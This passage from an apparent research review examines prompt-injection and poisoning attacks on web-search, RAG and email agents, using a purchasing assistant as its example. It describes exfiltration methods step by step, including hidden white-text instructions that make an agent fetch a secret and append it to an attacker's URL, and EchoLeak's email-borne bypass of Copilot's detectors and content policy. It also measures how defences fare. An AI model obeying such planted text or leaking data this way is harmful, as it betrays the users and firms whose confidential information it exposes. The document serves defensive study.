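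In a validation test, 86.1% of the résumés the detector flagged contained an injection, which would imply about 1,750 true cases here. The researchers still consider their estimate a lower bound, which would be right if the detector misses more injections than it wrongly reports.

The corrected rate is still more than 1,000 times the rate for web pages in Common Crawl. By the earlier exposure formula, a screening agent that read 200 randomly chosen résumés would have a more than 80% chance of encountering an injection, compared with 0.16% for 200 random web pages.

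Motive probably explains much of the difference. Most website owners have nothing to gain from manipulating a particular agent, while every applicant wants a good score, can guess the screening questions, and knows where to put the text. Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 injections promoting a job candidate in the whole web collection.

Résumés may be an extreme case, and the study gives no rate for ordinary email or for files that only staff can edit. But a supplier sending a quote is in much the same position as a job applicant, so a mixed-source assistant that reads a few dozen quotes could encounter more hostile text than an open-web agent that reads hundreds of pages.

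## Experiments that vary what web agents read

Researchers build sandboxes to test what an agent does after reading a hostile page, which counting such pages does not show. In a sandbox, they can plant text in the agent's search results without publishing anything on the real web, then ask the same question with and without that text and compare the answers.

Most of these experiments measure how often planted text changes an agent's answer once the agent has the text, not how often a search would return it. Some count an attack as successful if the agent mentions a fake product, while others require the agent to rank the product first, so a 30% success rate in one experiment can be more serious than a 60% rate in another.

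### One unreliable site among real results

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents real Google results plus one unreliable site written by a language model. The 300 test cases covered five risks, with 60 cases each: advertising, bias, harmful output, prompt injection and misinformation. The unreliable site came last in the results of the agent's first search and did not appear in later searches, so the agent could check the site's claims elsewhere.

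Dong and colleagues tested 17 models in up to three set-ups. The highest attack success rate was for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025:

| Set-up | How the agent searches | All cases | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search workflow | Once, using the user's exact words | 90.5% | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Tool calling | Up to three searches of its own choice | 77.8% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
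| Deep research | Up to three rounds of two searches | 57.4% | 9.4% | 77.2% |

The 90.5% figure is far from typical. Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if its planted site had already misled a weaker model, Qwen3-8B. This filter removed many attacks that would have failed. Stronger models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling gave the unsafe answer in 4.6% of runs. These tests date from late 2025, and newer models may be more resistant.

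The last two columns are more informative than the headline rate. In the deep-research set-up, the model rarely followed injected commands but repeated most of the misinformation. This is probably because commands stand out on a web page more than false claims, which look like the information the agent was searching for.

Extra searches reduced the attack's success rate only when the agent was required to make them. When Dong and colleagues forced the tool-calling agent to search three times, the attack succeeded in 49.9% of runs, compared with 36.7% when they forced it to search nine times. When the agent could choose how often to search, the rate stayed at about 74% whether the limit was three or nine, because the agent often stopped searching early. A purchasing assistant that is allowed to check a supplier's claim may therefore never do so.

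This experiment favours the agent in one respect, because the attacker plants only one site. If each search returns five real results, the planted site is one of six results after the first search but only one of 46 after nine. Luo and colleagues describe a stronger attack called Breadcrumbing, which adds one controlled entry to the results of every search. The attacker's share then stays at one in six however long the agent searches, and each new entry can support the previous ones. They report that agents often dilute the effect of a single planted page by cross-checking, but that coordinated entries raise the success rate significantly, though they give no figures for the increase. They conclude that researchers should measure an attacker's strength by the number of entries planted per round rather than in total.

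Few attackers have that much control over search results, but poor sources are common even without an attacker. In a sample of 8,933 top-ranked results, Dong and colleagues classed 4.3% as content farms or similarly unreliable sites. They also asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search. Its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

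### A short addition to a popular page

The WARP attack, which adds about 13 words to a popular page, depends on research agents retrieving the same pages repeatedly. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, first ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved led to user-generated content, and they retrieved the same few pages repeatedly. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

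For each topic, Zhang and colleagues chose the user-written page that an agent had retrieved most often. Whenever that page came up in a search, their software intercepted the results and inserted a sentence promoting something fictitious, so the real page never changed. In one run, a sentence added to a Reddit post about restaurants in Austin led Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent restaurant and cite the post as its source.

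| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report cited the page | Report named the fake entity | Named it, among runs that returned the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract describes 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the attacker's content, and Luo and colleagues repeat that description. The detailed results show that these figures are the share of reports that named the fake entity, counting only runs in which the search returned the altered page. Across all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the page and 22% to 37% named the entity. Naming the entity is also a weak measure of an attack's success, because a purchasing assistant that listed a fake glove supplier as one of six options would count as a success for the attacker even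 if the buyer chose another firm.

The topic made a large difference. When the altered page came up, STORM always named a fake roadside assistance service and never named a fake cryptocurrency, while Co-STORM named the service 67% of the time and the cryptocurrency 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown roadside service fits naturally into a list of alternatives, while a model is more likely to treat an unknown cryptocurrency as suspect.

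In the main test, the agents saw only the snippet that a search engine shows under each result. Snippets average about 25 words, so the attacker's sentence made up around a third of the text from that page. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the agents complete Reddit threads, adding about 130 words of promotion to the end of up to three pages per topic. The promotion made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. Among runs that returned an altered page, 30% to 53% of reports still named the fake entity, so burying the text in a long thread gave little protection.

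A real attacker would face more obstacles. Zhang and colleagues chose their target pages from the agents' search logs, but an outsider would have to guess them from ordinary searches. The main test also assumes that the added sentence appears in the snippet, and neither test accounts for moderators deleting it. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

The attack depends on how much user-generated content an agent reads, and this varies between products. In answers to the same 176 questions, 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to user-generated content, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) from OpenAI Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on either product without publishing false text on the live web, which they considered unethical.

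### Planted pages that support one another

A buyer who doubts one review might look for a second opinion, and an attacker can supply that too. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten agents on shopping questions, using a collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones. None of the planted pages contained instructions. The false claim about each invented brand stayed the same at all three levels of the attack, as did the number of planted pages, but the presentation changed:

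- At the first level, pages such as personal posts simply asserted the claim.
- At the second, the claim was part of an otherwise ordinary guide, ranking or review.
- At the third, official-looking pages backed it up with ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback.

As the evidence became more elaborate, agents became worse at recognising it as suspect. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap. However, their third level changes both the apparent authority of the pages and the amount of corroboration, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

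Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, come closer to separating them. They measured endorsement, meaning that the agent's final answer recommends what the attacker wanted. Each of 13 models answered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, once with clean results and once under each of six attack conditions, for a total of 44 clean cases and 264 attack cases per model.

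| What the attacker planted | Results replaced | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands hidden in the page's code | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False claims hidden in the page's code | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false snippet above a neutral page | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| A page posing as an institution | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Separate sources that appear to agree | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
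| A fake authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden commands worked in only two of 572 attempts. The most successful attack was a chain of sources that all depended on one fake authority. Many of the models apparently treated the chain as three sources, though it should count as one.

The last two conditions also used more pages, which might have explained their success. Chen and colleagues tested this separately and found that success rose with the number of distinct sources but not when the same source appeared repeatedly. The position of the planted pages in the results made little difference. An attacker trying to influence the purchasing assistant would therefore gain more from three sites that look unrelated than from three copies of one site.

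The attacks' success rate varied even more by model than by method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed the attacker's choice in none of its 264 attack cases, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8% and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. The models that best resisted these attacks often made mistakes in a smaller test about whether to install add-on skills for agents. GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated skills in 17 of 18 cases when several sources appeared to agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead rejected OpenClaw, a genuine agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases with no attack.

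An attack can also influence an answer that doesn't endorse the attacker's claim. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer moved towards that claim on a scale from 0 to 1. In 15% of the cases where the citation chain failed, the answer still moved by at least 0.3.

### Changing the basis of comparison

The false pages in these experiments mostly promote the attacker's product. Luo and colleagues tested a less direct attack, called agenda seeding, in which the attacker invents a new standard for judging products. The supplier in the earlier example, who presents a made-up certificate as the measure of a good safety harness, would be using this attack.

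Their sandbox covered 20 types of consumer product, such as portable power stations and robot vacuums. For each type, they invented five products and scored each one on four ordinary buying criteria. One product led on three criteria and was the correct recommendation. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend the product that really ranked third. Because the products were fictitious, the models could not rely on anything they had learned in training.

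A language model then wrote 18 honest pages for each type of product, including reviews, forum threads and buying guides. In a sparse version, the product type under test had only six, as an obscure topic might. The attacker could add three pages on three different domains, and Luo and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Promotion: all three pages claim that the attacker's product is the best overall.
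- Promotion with injection: the pages are the same, but each ends with a sentence asking AI assistants to make the product their top pick.
- Agenda seeding: the first page is a sensible buying guide that agrees with the mainstream reviews and never mentions the attacker's product. It adds that most reviewers overlook one important measurement, which does not exist. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, show the attacker's product far ahead on that measurement.

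For power stations, the invented measurement was a "Transient Load Stability Index". In one run, the agent's first searches found the buying guide and the explainer. It then searched for the index by name, found the laboratory report and ranked the attacker's product first, although that product was not the best on any of the four real criteria.

The agent worked in three rounds, choosing new searches after each round based on what it had read, then wrote a report with a ranking. Luo and colleagues ran it 3,520 times in total, using Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. Each percentage below comes from 100 runs across the three models.

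| Attack | Attacker's product first, 18 honest pages | Attacker's product first, 6 honest pages | Correct product first, 18 honest pages | Correct product first, 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Promotion | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| Promotion with injection | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

The agents read the promotional pages in every run and nearly always cited them, but agreed with the honest pages, which were the majority. In agenda seeding, the attacker invents a measurement, so no honest page discusses it or contradicts the attacker's claims about it. At least 96% of the reports under this attack mentioned the measurement.

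Reports that mentioned the measurement did not always rank the attacker's product first. DeepSeek's model included the measurement in all its reports but put the product first in only 2.5% of runs with 18 honest pages and 7.5% of runs with six. The corresponding rates were 22.5% and 47.5% for Qwen's model, and 30% in both cases for Kimi-K3. All three models resisted plain promotion about equally well, so a test using only plain promotion would have revealed little about their weakness to a false criterion.

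The low success rates for prompt injection show that an agent can ignore a crude command and still reach a conclusion the attacker chose. They are not evidence that prompt injection is generally weak, because the attacker used one plain sentence and never adapted it.

### How the defences fared

Luo and colleagues tried four defences against agenda seeding. They ran the main comparison on the Qwen and DeepSeek models, with 160 runs for each percentage.

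| Defence | Correct product first, no attack | Attacker's product first, agenda seeding | Attacker's product first, two sites naming the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| Injection detection | 100% | 20.0% | Not tested |
| Keeping searches close to the question | 100% | 20.0% | Not tested |
| Instruction to verify claims | 86.2% | 8.8% | 6.9% |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 15.0% | 17.5% |

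Injection detection flagged every page that contained a command but none of the agenda-seeding pages, because those contained no commands. It also increased the agent's token use by 69%.

The second defence discarded follow-up searches that strayed too far from the user's question. In an earlier study of a different attack, it had cut the share of infected runs from 38.5% to 18.3% in a test of ten questions. Here it removed only 39% of the searches for the invented measurement, because it is reasonable to ask about stability when choosing a power station. Agents also often found the attacker's pages in the first round, before the defence could take effect.

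Telling the agent to cross-check claims and distrust measurements from only a few sources had the largest effect, but it also made the agent distrust honest pages. Even without an attack, the agent made no recommendation in 12.5% of runs. Under attack, it ranked the correct product first 66.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% with no defence. The instruction worked mostly by making the agent reach fewer conclusions. A company may still accept this if it would rather its purchasing assistant refer a decision to the buyer than recommend the wrong harness.

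Luo and colleagues' own proposal is provenance tagging, in which software tracks which site first mentioned each named concept. If the agent searches for a concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the software labels the resulting pages as descending from a single source. Claims supported only by those pages must not decide the agent's conclusion. The reasoning is that every page found by searching for an invented measurement will mention it, whether or not the measurement matters.

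The tags did not reduce accuracy, and they prevented 8 of the 32 attacks that succeeded without them. But they appeared in only about a fifth of the attacked runs, because the agent often found two of the attacker's sites in its first round. Luo and colleagues next replaced the technical explainer with a second buying guide on another domain, so that two sites named the measurement from the start. Tagging then lowered the attacker's success rate from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference of two runs that could easily be chance. An attacker can therefore defeat a rule that counts sites by registering one more domain. A better rule would have to detect that the sites had the same owner or appeared at the same time.

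Warnings also had limited effect in the other experiments. Dong and colleagues found a reminder about unreliable websites largely ineffective. Bi and colleagues found that a cautious prompt led agents to verify more, but agents that had already accepted a false claim rarely corrected it. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a separate filter worked better than the reminder, cutting successful attacks by about half. The filter used GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that had performed badly as an agent. This suggests that the model can judge a source when that is its only task but often fails to while answering a question.

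Filters that look for odd wording could make matters worse. Zhang and colleagues tried detectors that flag text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the attacker's polished sentences scored as more natural than real Reddit comments. Blocking the main user-generated sites stopped their attack and lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They doubt that the score reflects the loss of first-hand accounts, which are often why people consult a forum. A blocklist also misses any user-written site that isn't on it.

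### Whether reading more dilutes an attack

Reading more pages gives an agent more genuine evidence, but also more chances to find the attacker's text. Dong and colleagues could test only the first effect with their forced searches, because the planted site was always in the first set of results. They also found that attacks succeeded less often when each search returned more genuine results.

The WARP experiment allows for both effects of wider reading, more exposure to attacks and less chance of repeating them, because agents saw the altered page only when the search engine returned it. STORM retrieved an average of 28 pages per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink about 6. STORM was the most likely to retrieve the altered page and to name the fake entity in its report. Once they had the page, STORM and Co-STORM named the entity about equally often, so STORM's wider reading exposed it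 to more attacks without making it much less likely to repeat them. Three agents with different designs are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that wide reading is not a reliable defence.

Further searching can also lead an agent to the attacker's pages. In a smaller test of agenda seeding, with two models and the full set of honest pages, the attacker's product came first in 6.2% of runs when the agent had one round of searches and 12.5% when it had three. The difference was not statistically significant, but the main experiment showed how extra searches could help the attacker. In 53% of its runs with 18 honest pages, the pages about the invented measurement first appeared in a follow-up search. Even accurate evidence can lower search agents' accuracy if it is distracting, by an average of 5.9 percentage points in a study cited by Luo and colleagues.

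Together, the experiments suggest that extra reading helps when it reduces the attacker's share of the relevant evidence. For example, a fake review of safety gloves would be less persuasive if the assistant also read ten more independent reviews. But if a supplier invented a certificate, ten more searches for it would mostly find the supplier's own pages, which the assistant might mistake for confirmation.

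### What the sandboxes assume about ranking

Researchers who build a sandbox control how easily the agent finds the hostile page, and most of these experiments made it easy. Dong and colleagues always inserted their site into the results of the agent's first search. Chen and colleagues replaced the top one or three results and made sure that the agent's first search returned the replacements. Luo and colleagues used a standard keyword-matching method to search a few hundred pages, and the agents read at least one of the attacker's pages in 99% to 100% of runs. Bi and colleagues let agents search a larger collection, but scored an attack only if the agent had seen the fake brand.

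Their results are therefore best read as success rates for an attacker whose page has already reached the agent. On the open web, a new site would have to outrank established ones and avoid spam filters. If a supplier's three pages reached the purchasing assistant in 5% of relevant runs, a 28% success rate would fall to 1.4% overall. The 5% is illustrative, since none of these experiments measured how often a newly published page reaches a commercial agent. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed tested a planted page from start to finish on a commercial research product.

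WARP tests ranking more realistically because it used live Google results and pages that already ranked well. Its attack success rates still depend on the attacker choosing the right page and the added text not being removed. Attacks are probably easier on obscure topics, because a new page has fewer competitors and the agent finds less evidence against its claims.

A supplier who emails a purchasing assistant that reads its whole mailbox doesn't need a high search ranking to be read. The assumption in these experiments that the agent reads the text being tested is unrealistic for an ordinary website, but it is reasonable for a mixed-source assistant like this one. A model may, however, trust an email more or less than it trusts a web page.

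## Experiments on private data, with and without a web tool

A purchasing assistant can read every message in a small mailbox, but not every document a large company holds. It has to search the company's files for relevant passages, much as an open-web agent searches the web. An attacker who gets text into those files therefore still needs the assistant's search to return it.

### How an agent searches private files

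Most agents of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the language model's context. The software splits each document into chunks, often of about a hundred words. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the buyer asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too, compares it with every chunk's vector, and passes the few most similar chunks to the language model.

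An older method, BM25, scores a chunk by how often it contains the question's words. Hybrid retrieval combines the two scores:

score = α × (vector score) + (1 − α) × (keyword score)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of each method.

To poison such a system, an attacker has to get text into the collection, have the software select it, and have it change the model's answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call the last two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They assume the attacker can add text, and suggest that an insider could do this with a company's private files.

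### Five passages among 2.7 million

Zou and colleagues started each planted text with a copy of the question, so that the text would closely resemble it. They then added a false passage of about 30 words, which GPT-4 wrote to support the attacker's answer. They planted five such texts per question among 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. A system using Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 test questions. The rate was 3% when the planted texts contained only the question and 69% when they contained only the false passage.

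This result is less surprising than the size of the collection suggests, because the model was given almost nothing but the attacker's text. The attacker had planted five passages, the software passed five to the model, and about 96% of the passages retrieved were the attacker's. The web experiments showed a milder version of this effect. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the attacker supplied more of the relevant evidence.

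Zou and colleagues also gave their attacker the exact wording of each question. A supplier might guess that a buyer will ask about cut-resistant gloves, but not how the buyer will word the question.

### Unknown questions and mixed retrieval

Later researchers have tried to reduce what an attacker needs. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and still reports that its attack outperforms earlier ones. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes an attack that requires no advance knowledge of users' questions.

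Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, argue that the earlier success rates overstate how well these attacks work on practical systems. Splitting a document can cut a planted passage in two, and slightly rewording the question could halve an attack's success rate. They trained a small model to write passages that still work after such splitting and rewording. With one planted text of about 31 words, their attack succeeded on 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books, compared with 54% for the best earlier method. Rewording the questions lowered their success rate by only 7%. The attacker knew nothing about the target's software but had to know the substance of the user's question in advance.

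*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures how much of a query an attacker needs to know to get planted text retrieved. On 162 long scientific queries, an attacker who knew two random terms from each, about a fifth of the usable terms, got planted text into the hybrid retrieval results for 39.5% of them. An attacker who knew the whole query and planted five documents succeeded every time against one modern embedding model. Adding an injected command to those documents barely affected retrieval. These are only retrieval rates, and a model might have ignored the planted text.

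Hybrid search, which combines vector and keyword search, has been proposed as a defence because a text tuned to match a question's vector may not contain its keywords. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested an attack that works only if the software retrieves two planted documents together. In a collection of 67,941 posts from a security question-and-answer site, the software retrieved both documents in 38% of 50 attacks with vector search and in none with hybrid search. When Thornton optimised the documents for both methods, the rate with hybrid search rose to between 20% and 44%. That test used a sample of only 2,000 posts, so the planted documents had fewer competitors.

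A second test suggests that the defence depends heavily on the collection. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, hybrid search retrieved both planted documents in all 25 trials. Thornton still reports a 0% success rate for the attack, because the documents also came up for harmless questions and the test required them to stay hidden there. That requirement wouldn't matter to a supplier promoting its harnesses, which wouldn't mind its brochure appearing in other searches.

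Thornton also put the planted documents directly into the contexts of five models. GPT-5.3 repeated the attacker's instructions to the user in 46.7% of cases and Llama 4 in 93.3%, though each model faced only 15 scenarios.

All of these attacks start with the attacker's text already in the collection. No published study seems to vary who can write to the files and measure the effect. For a staff-only assistant, restricting who can write to the files is the main protection against outsiders, so the 97% figure is a poor guide to its overall risk. The figure is more relevant to a mixed-source assistant that automatically files every brochure suppliers upload.

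### A contest to hijack an email assistant

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot showed in 2025 that attackers can get into real products through inbound email. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested this route with a public contest in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant.

Each contestant wrote an email to a user whose assistant could read and send messages. The aim was to make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address, which the user had not requested. The contest had four levels:

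- At level 1, the assistant summarised the user's two most recent emails, including the attacker's.
- At level 2, it summarised ten emails, with the attacker's in the middle.
- At level 3, it searched the mailbox for emails about a project, so the attacker's email had to rank among the ten most relevant.
- At level 4, it searched for emails about a budget, and the attacker had to make it send out a profit forecast from another message.

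The main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, combined these levels with two models and five defensive set-ups to make 40 challenges. Contestants submitted 370,724 emails. Fewer than 1% reached the model, avoided detection and made the assistant send the right message to the right address.

The detectors flagged about 21,400 emails that had produced exactly the action the attacker wanted and missed about 3,000 others that had done so. Contestants faced a trade-off, because wording forceful enough to control the model was easier to detect. The assistant tried to send a message in about 19% of the cases that the detectors flagged and 4% of those they missed.

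The figure of less than 1% includes every failed draft, so it understates what a persistent attacker can do. The next table gives the share of teams that eventually solved level 4 against GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two models. The last column is an average over all four levels and includes only teams that succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Teams that solved level 4 | Average failed attempts before success |
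|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Looks for wording typical of attacks | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | Marks emails as data and tells the model not to obey them | 52.9% | – |
| TaskTracker | Checks whether an email shifts the model's internal activity away from the task | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | Asks a language model whether the email is an attack | 31.8% | 506 |
| All four | An attack must get past every defence | 16.6% | – |

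About one team in six got the profit forecast past all the defences. Unlike a real supplier, contestants knew which defences they faced, received feedback on each attempt and suffered no consequences for failing. An outsider sending 500 suspicious emails to a purchasing department would probably attract attention.

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a second phase in March and April 2025 with stronger defences, which drew another 90,916 submissions. Nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. They changed several defences at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped. They also dropped the two levels that involved searching the mailbox.

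After the contest, they replayed the collected attacks on other models without the external detectors. The attacks triggered an unauthorised email in 58% of cases with GPT-4o, 47% with GPT-5 mini and 22.8% with GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. They then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked. Of these, 90 (18%) succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2. They did not refine the new attacks that failed, so a determined attacker could expect a higher success rate.

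### One hostile page and a private knowledge base

The contest's assistant had no web access. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave a web tool to an agent that could also search a company's confidential knowledge base. Their scenario closely matches the purchasing assistant's. An engineering firm's agent looks for suppliers online, and the firm's internal files contain budget details for a fictional "Project Alpha."

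The attack required only one page:

1. The user asks the agent to summarise a blog post.
2. The agent fetches the post, which contains an ordinary encyclopedia extract and some instructions in white text on a white background.
3. Following those instructions, the agent looks up the Project Alpha secret in the knowledge base.
4. The agent adds the secret to a web address on the attacker's server and requests that address with the same web tool.
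5. The server records the request, and the attacker reads the secret from its log.

The user asked for nothing confidential, and the agent had not opened the secret before it read the page. An attacker can therefore make an agent fetch private data. A developer can't protect the budget just by making sure it is closed when browsing starts, and has to prevent the agent from accessing the files.

Rall and colleagues wrote 89 versions of the hidden instructions and prepared each in 12 forms, including the original, a Hindi translation and several encodings. They ran each of the 1,068 combinations once on 28 models. Grok 4 sent out the secret in 72.4% of runs, and the next highest model, Mercury, did so in 29.1%. Fifteen models did so in less than 2% of runs, and six never did, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.

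Model size did not explain the differences in leak rates. The larger of two Hermes 4 models leaked the secret less often than the smaller one (0.1% compared with 6.0%), but the larger of two Qwen3 models leaked it more often (28.3% compared with 8.2%). Rall and colleagues attribute the low rates of OpenAI's models to training that teaches them to give instructions in tool results less authority than those from developers and users.

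Rall and colleagues sent the agent straight to their page, so these figures, like those from SAFESEARCH, measure how often an agent complies but not how often it would encounter such a page.

Running each combination only once also makes a 5% success rate ambiguous. It could mean that every version of the attack works one time in 20, or that one version in 20 works every time. The second possibility is worse for a company, because an attacker who finds a reliable version can keep using it.

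### How much the wording matters

A later experiment points towards the second possibility. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave agents a secret token and a page to summarise, then checked whether they sent the token to an unapproved address. GPT-4o never sent the token in 200 runs covering ten ordinary kinds of injection. When they reworded the page so that the token looked like a routine technical part of the request, such as a checksum, the model sent it in 40% of runs overall and in every run with the two most effective versions.

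They then rewrote one of those two versions in five ways. The success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and an attacker who tried three of the five at random would have about a 96% chance of finding one that worked. Inventing a new approach was much harder. Thirteen new pages that used other pretexts failed in all 130 runs.

Telling the model that the token was confidential made little difference. The reworded attacks succeeded in 31.9% of runs with that instruction and 38.1% without it, a gap that could easily be chance. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the request as part of its task and never recognised it as a disclosure. A low score on a fixed set of attacks, like GPT-5 nano's 0% in Rall and colleagues' test, is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can try different wordings.

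Lan and colleagues found an even higher rate with the link previews described earlier. An agent using a small Qwen model sent out private data in about 89% of 480 runs. The data was already in the model's context, which made the attack easier than one that starts with a search of a knowledge base. In 95% of the successful attacks, a safety check on the agent's final answer found nothing wrong, because the data had left in a web request and the answer was an ordinary summary.

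We can't infer much about current models from either experiment, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the Qwen model has only 7 billion parameters. Rahman and Kim also tried their attacks on the ChatGPT product, and none of 48 valid trials succeeded, but they couldn't tell whether the model or the software around it was responsible. The best evidence on newer models comes from the email attacks, where rates of 2% for GPT-5.2 and 18% for GPT-5.4-mini suggest that resistance has improved unevenly. Nobody seems to have repeated Rall and colleagues' test on the leading models of late 2026.

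### What the web tool changes

In Rall and colleagues' experiment, the agent received the instruction and leaked the secret through the same web tool.

How much a web tool adds to the attack surface depends on what the assistant could already do. A staff-only purchasing assistant gains both outside writers and an outbound channel. A mixed-source assistant that reads suppliers' emails but can't reply already has outside writers, and the web tool gives those writers an outbound channel. A supplier could email an instruction to open a web address containing the budget figures, and the attack would not need a hostile web page. If the assistant can already send email, the web tool adds many more possible writers and a second outbound channel that leaves no copy in the sent-mail folder.

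An agent's web searches can also leak private data without any attack. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines research agents that combine private company documents with web searches. Each search may look harmless, but together they can reveal what the company is investigating and what its documents contain. For example, the purchasing assistant might search for harnesses for 200 workers, then for suppliers near a particular town, then for delivery before March. Anyone who can see all three searches could infer that the company is about to open a site there.

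Some experimental evidence suggests that removing an agent's tools limits what an attacker can make it do. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports a small test in which injected text in tool results achieved the attacker's goal in 14.8% of 108 runs. When the software offered the agent only two or three tools at a time, the rate fell to zero, largely because the tools the attacker needed were usually missing. The test covered one agent and six tasks and did not measure the effect of web access separately.

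No published study seems to compare the same agent, with the same model and private files, before and after it gains a web tool. Rall and colleagues tested only with a web tool, and Abdelnabi and colleagues only without one. The difference between their success rates doesn't measure the effect of adding the tool, because the studies also used different models, attacks and goals.

A proper comparison would plant the same hostile text in an internal file and on a web page, and test each with and without an outbound channel. Without an outbound channel, data theft would be zero by design, so it would be more informative to measure how often the text changed the assistant's recommendation.

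## Failures reported in deployed products

The experiments on private data used agents that researchers had built or simulated. Researchers who attack a finished product also have to get past the developer's defenses around the model, such as injection detectors and limits on where data can go. If they succeed, they have proved that an outsider's text can make the product leak private data.

EchoLeak, Comet and the other cases here were all demonstrations by researchers, and none has a confirmed victim. Some involve assistants that answer employees' questions from company data, and others agents that act in a web browser.

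### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chat messages. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them an email. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak private data. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains the attack:

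1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions seem meant for the human recipient and never mention AI, which got them past Microsoft's injection detector.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot's search retrieves the email.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot takes the most sensitive information in its context and puts it in the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server.

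Because the attacker did not know what the employee would ask, Aim's researchers wrote a long email with many sections. Each section claimed to be a guide to a common topic, such as staff onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions. If the software splits a long email into chunks, each section has its own chance of matching a question. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

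Microsoft had two protections against the last step. Its software removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common format that puts the address on a separate line. The page that displayed the answers also had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a browser may load content. The list excluded the attacker's server but included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address in a request. The employee's browser therefore contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data to the attacker.

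The web page that displayed Copilot's answers provided the outbound channel in Willison's lethal trifecta, even though Copilot could not send emails or open outside websites. A developer who checked only Copilot's tools would have missed this channel.

The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chat messages and any document Copilot had retrieved, but not everything the employee could open. If the purchasing assistant had the same flaw, a supplier's email could make it leak the budget, but only if the budget was already in its context, for example because the buyer had asked about it.

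Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, so customers did not have to install anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds that Microsoft began removing the unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Those options address the cause more directly, but a purchasing assistant that ignored outside messages could not compare suppliers' quotes.

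EchoLeak targeted a real product, but the only known thefts of data happened in Aim's own tests, and Microsoft told Aim that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit and the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to steal data from a production system.

### ForcedLeak

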